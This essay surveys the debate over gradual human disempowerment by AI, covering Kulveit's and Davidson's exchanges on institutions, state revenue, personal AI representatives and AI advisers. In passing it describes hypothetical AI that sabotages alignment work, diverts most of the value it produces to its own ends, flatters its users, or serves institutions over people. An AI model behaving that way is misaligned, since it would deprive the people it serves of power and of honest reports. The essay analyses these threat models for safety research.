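Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence spreads between the economy, the state and culture as readily as good influence, so a healthy state can't be relied on to restrain a misaligned economy, nor public opinion to restrain a misaligned state. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI also gives people in all three systems reasons to hand over work to it at the same time, so any system that is supposed to correct the others may be weakening too.

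Fixing one institution can create problems in another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone. People have money, so the economy still responds to them as consumers. The state used to have a reason to listen to them because it relied on taxes on their work. But now it doesn't need those taxes, and people depend on it for their income. The paper calls this shifting the burden, because the alignment of the economy now rests on the alignment of the state.

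To get around this, Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI once, give everyone a sum of money, and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income that didn't need a new political decision every year. Kulveit's objection to relying on capital applies here too. Ownership exists only as long as the state enforces it, so the state becomes "a more load-bearing component of the system". Davidson asked how the state could become more load-bearing when everything already depends on it today.

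A government that seized its workers' wages today would soon have less work to tax. If it seized AI company shares from people who no longer worked, the companies would go on producing as before. Granting people shares would still help, because confiscating property from the whole population is more conspicuous than failing to raise a benefit in line with prices. The grants would make it harder to take away what people have, but would not make the state any more dependent on the people who hold them.

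The same difficulty arises with culture. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what they see, but this would give it more control over what they believe about the government. Giving voters more direct power would make the state more responsive to them, but it would also give more influence over the state to the people or AI systems shaping voters' opinions.

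## Whether the argument needs institutions to be agents

The hypothetical state with a revenue of 100 grants rights whenever its citizens could withhold more revenue than the rights cost. Perhaps nobody in such a state makes this calculation. Ministers fear a tax strike, generals fear a mutiny, and governments that ignore both threats tend to fall, so the governments that last are mostly those that granted rights when refusing them was expensive. But the state may also have a goal of its own, such as survival, that outlasts each minister and that officials learn to serve.

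The gradual disempowerment argument therefore has two readings. On the weak reading, incentives and selection alone explain what institutions do. The people in them respond to rewards, and institutions that respond badly shrink or disappear. On the strong reading, some institutions have goals of their own, and AI systems can serve those goals. Here, an institution has goals in the sense that attributing goals to it predicts what it does.

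The weak reading is enough for most of the paper's six claims. David Duvenaud, one of its co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that once most people no longer do productive work there will be "basically no alpha in humans", meaning no extra return from investing in them. Investors will then ask why they are still funding universities when automated alternatives pay better. This can happen without any investor wishing people ill and without the capital market having goals. Nearly everything the paper claims about the economy and culture also has to rest on the weak reading, since neither is a superagent as a whole.

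The strong reading matters most for the paper's worst case, in which states pursue their own survival and treat people as threats. It also affects who is likely to lose. Incentives can easily explain why a state would neglect citizens whose taxes it no longer needs, but presidents and chief executives usually benefit from such changes. They are more likely to lose along with everyone else if their institution's goals differ from their own and its AI systems serve the institution.

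### What "misaligned" refers to

Suppose a bank's AI systems follow its policies perfectly, and the policies ruin many of its borrowers. Every AI system is aligned with its operator. But if the bank counts as an agent, its goals conflict with those of the people it deals with, so the claim that there is no misaligned agent is true only of the AI systems. Someone who prefers the weak reading would describe the same facts as bad incentives.

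This ambiguity makes it harder to settle whether gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI. In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit wrote that it doesn't if an aligned system is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. He thought misalignment was required if "aligned" means that the system does what humanity as a whole would want after knowing more and thinking longer. Davidson found the clarification useful but still disagreed about the first definition.

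Some harms involve no misaligned agent of either kind. A commenter who replied on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even if an AI system advised them to. The commenter suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and rules that discourage companies from going public. Another commenter answered that such laws restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the winners would be the humans who are allowed to invest.

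### Leaders with obedient AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few humans. He accepts that economic, political and cultural changes could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it, but he doubts that the people at the top would lose power too. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and by his estimate dozens of people control them. If researchers solve alignment, those people will have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them if they are heading for catastrophe. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

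Davidson also doubts that AI will stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while disempowerment unfolds. If they are aligned well enough to make progress, each generation can help align the next. If they sabotage the work instead, the danger is the familiar one of power-seeking AI. He allows that the systems might neither help nor sabotage the work, but thinks people would probably notice.

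He also does not regard handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. If politicians rely on aligned AI to draft laws, he argues, the laws may well be better, and insisting on human judgement could be like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. Kulveit replied that this depends on whom the AI is aligned to. He expects institutional AI, meaning systems that work for an organisation as such, to serve the organisation's interests and not those of the people who nominally run it. He rejects the idea that dozens of people control states and large corporations. He wrote that the person nominally in charge is often "more a servant of the entity". For example, a chief executive who lost interest in growth might soon have to explain this to the board.

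Kulveit then posed a dilemma about the US government's AI systems. If they are aligned to the government and the state in general, no human has real power and officials merely approve what the systems decide. If they are aligned to particular people, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship. He expects both the state and its citizens to fight the second outcome.

Davidson asked what would make government AI loyal to the state rather than to its leaders, and why the leaders would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

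The dilemma partly answers the question about foresight. A president who rewrote the government's AI systems to serve the president would be doing what courts and legislatures exist to prevent, so perhaps no single leader would be free to change the systems' goals. But these bodies could change the goals together. A legislature could require the systems to carry out the result of every election, even one that abolished the agency running them. Voters would then have real power over a system loyal to the state and to no particular person. The dilemma leaves out this possibility, which remains open unless the systems come to serve what the state pursues in practice rather than what its constitution prescribes.

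Duvenaud describes how that could happen. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI system internally. Some people want its written principles to put world peace first, others want domestic interests first, and the principles end up as a muddled mixture. The system never manages to arrange global cooperation. Meanwhile, internal factions compete to edit its principles, until it concentrates on the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. The system need not disobey anyone. This is a plausible answer to Davidson's question about formal goals, because the factions are fighting over those goals. But a human may still run the winning power structure, so the example fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power as well as it fits Kulveit's prediction that no human will be in charge.

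### The example of British kings

Kulveit supported his view of leaders with the history of the British monarchy. The British state does much of its work in the king's name. HM Revenue and Customs and its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what they collected and could use the money, but now he has little control over either. Kulveit argued that an institution can keep its nominal head after it stops serving him, and that income collected in someone's name may give that person little power. He would say the same of humanity if governments taxed AI on people's behalf.

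One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power subtly or gradually. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. James II defied it again and lost the throne to a successor who accepted tighter limits. After revolutions in America and France, British kings gave up most of their remaining power because they could see what might happen if they refused. On this account, the AI equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest then surrendering, which is much closer to a conventional AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

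The same commenter thought that persuasion had played a smaller part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats who read them sincerely came to believe that the people should have more power. AI might persuade humans to give up power in a similar way. But the court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because few royalists were as witty, and wit would not be scarce in a world full of capable AI. Even if groups that favour humans paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest. Another commenter added that medieval lords had needed a royal court to settle their disputes, and that kings lost this justification as they acquired the absolute power they had long claimed.

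The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal authority and real power can separate, but not the further claim that no human ends up with the power, because Parliament consisted of people who took it deliberately. Charles I lost a civil war because enough of his subjects were willing to fight him. A ruler whose soldiers and tax collectors were AI systems loyal to him personally would not face that problem, which favours Davidson. The analogy works only if the systems are loyal to the institution, an assumption Davidson disputes.

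### How everyone could lose without superagents

Competition could also disempower everyone, and this does not require institutions to have goals. One of the paper's co-authors told Davidson that leaders may fail to coordinate because they must bargain over the gains from cooperation, and there is no clearly correct way to divide them. Leaders may also knowingly accept bad bargains. A leader might think, "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and agree to let an AI system do as it pleases with the leader's domain afterwards. Each such bargain puts pressure on leaders who care about the long term, because they must stay powerful in the short term to have any influence later.

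Davidson replied that this story involves misalignment, because otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI system that represented the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, saying that circumstances alone can force people to trade the future for the present. But the co-author mainly objected that if aligned AI is much less capable or more expensive than the alternative, competition may stop people from using it even after researchers have worked out how to build it.

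In a simple model from elsewhere in the debate about the paper, two rival teams each decide whether their humans should stay in charge. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must remain in control. If only the more powerful team survives, A wins and its humans are no longer in power. The usual reply is that B's AI could seek power in the same way and let the humans decide later how to use it, so B gives up almost nothing. This works if the AI is aligned and people don't need to check its decisions as it makes them. If they do, each check delays B, and it gradually falls behind.

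Davidson developed the competitive version further than his critics did. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting AI models for customers. In this world, using somewhat misaligned AI brings large competitive advantages, and people adopt ideologies that justify it. They stop caring about the distant future and prefer AI that flatters them. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to deploy AI systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they produce to their own purposes. Stopping this would take an agreement among hundreds of executives and officials, who do not trust one another's AI systems enough to make one.

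He then asked whether the story would still work if alignment had been solved. He thought it might if companies could build truthful AI but chose not to, because customers dislike hearing hard truths and the truth makes the companies look bad. People who insisted on truthful AI could protect their own share of the world's wealth, but that share might be less than 1 per cent. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he did not consider it a major threat. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own staff.

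This is a serious concession, because Davidson reached universal disempowerment with customers, companies and ideologies but no institution that pursues its own goals. It also shows that the weak reading has to assume that very many people, including most of those with the power to change course, will ignore their own long-term interests for a long time.

### Personal AI representatives

If institutions have AI working for them, one remedy is to give every person an AI system too, and the paper recommends developing AI delegates that can advocate for people. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that such delegates would help but would not be enough. In his illustration, humans have 60 per cent of the agency in the world, corporations 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. If everyone receives a personal AI representative, corporations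 and states will presumably get representatives as well, and theirs may be much more powerful because they can spend more on computing.

A short calculation shows why a personal gain could still leave people worse off relative to institutions. Suppose that AI multiplies the agency of corporations and states by *r* times as much as it multiplies people's. The human share then becomes

60 / (60 + 40*r*).

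At *r* = 1 the human share of the total stays at 60 per cent. It falls to half at *r* = 1.5 and to a third at *r* = 3. The last case would arise if AI made each person ten times as capable and each institution thirty times as capable. Everyone would have far better tools than before, but the human share would still have fallen from 60 per cent to 33.

Companies can already afford better lawyers than most people who sue them. Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap, because a company today thinks with human brains and is often no cleverer than the best person on the case, whom an opponent can outwit. A cheap personal model is much less likely to outwit the best model a company can buy. He also argues that brains are good at running a person but not very good at running a corporation, which has to divide its thinking among many people and loses information between them. A corporation therefore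 has more to gain from running on something other than brains, and he would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

Equal computing power would not remove the problem. A company can design its AI systems to share information and pursue one strategy, while representatives of millions of people with different goals must first agree on one. Kulveit admits that it is unclear how unequal intelligence affects bargaining. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

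The calculation counts companies separately from the people who own them, which makes sense only on the strong reading. If a company is just a tool of its shareholders, its AI increases their power, and the result is inequality among humans, as Davidson predicts. One commenter under Kulveit's post asked why companies would act in ways that are catastrophic for their shareholders. Another reached a conclusion similar to Kulveit's without assuming superagents. Large fortunes tend to earn higher returns than small ones, so the advisers of the richest people might disempower more than 99 per cent of humanity even if every adviser were equally intelligent.

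Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state that is committed to empowering its citizens. One commenter had already proposed such a system, in which a government would run an equally powerful representative for each citizen, adjusted to that citizen's values. The representatives would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. The commenter thought this would work only if the government, or an AI system with good values, banned unregulated personal AI, since otherwise the rich and the reckless would gain an advantage. Such a parliament would deal with inequality of computing power and give the representatives a way to reach decisions. But the state would have to keep running the system for its citizens' benefit even when it no longer needed their labour, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that it would.

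Another commenter was more hopeful about coordination, arguing that representatives with shared values could cooperate much better than human negotiators do. Duvenaud regards this as the crux, but is unsure whether collective action will become easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. Or they might each rush to commit to threats before the others can, while the less sophisticated ones refuse a complicated compromise for fear that it will eventually disempower them.

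Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city and have human advocates to represent them. Some monkeys have better access to advocates than others. Businesses and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, and the advocates cannot always earn money as freely as humans who work only for themselves. Although the advocates stay loyal, even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. The story depends on the assumption that representing someone makes an advocate less productive. Davidson would reject that assumption for AI, since people could let their systems earn as much as possible and collect the proceeds later.

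### Advisers who would warn their users

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that AI systems that are really aligned with a person or organisation will work against gradual disempowerment on that client's behalf. If people ask a wise AI adviser where a policy leads and hear that it will leave them powerless, they will choose another policy. Not everyone needs to ask, he argues. Some shareholders, directors and officials will want to know whether they are about to lose their power, and he expects their self-interest to be enough to keep some humans in control. Duvenaud called the objection obvious and acknowledged that the paper had not directly addressed it.

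The idea is older than the paper. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit quotes a scenario, apparently by the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, in which things go badly despite nearly perfect alignment and no deception. The scenario's author thought it less than 50 per cent likely, mainly because people could use AI to predict the outcome and ask how to avoid it.

Duvenaud replied to Greenblatt that a warning helps only if people are able to act on it. If coordinating is easy, "we might be fine". If it is hard, people may go ahead even though they know the danger. On this view, even if advisers tell every company that the race is dangerous, it may still be unsafe for any one company to leave.

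Kulveit's own reply depends more on the strong reading. He imagines an adviser that politely tells its user that people are indeed losing power, and that avoiding this would require massive government reform. The adviser then says it can't help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned systems are monitoring it, and offers advice on mental health instead. The joke shows a real gap in the objection, since an adviser can be honest about a problem and still be forbidden to help solve it. It is less persuasive about democracies, where campaigning for such reform is legal.

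Advisers also help only if people listen to them. One commenter asked Davidson why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers or follow bad advice today, if good advice is all they need. Davidson replied that the answer may depend on how bad the outcome is. He found it more plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn people adequately about a future that falls far short of what was possible than about one in which everyone dies.
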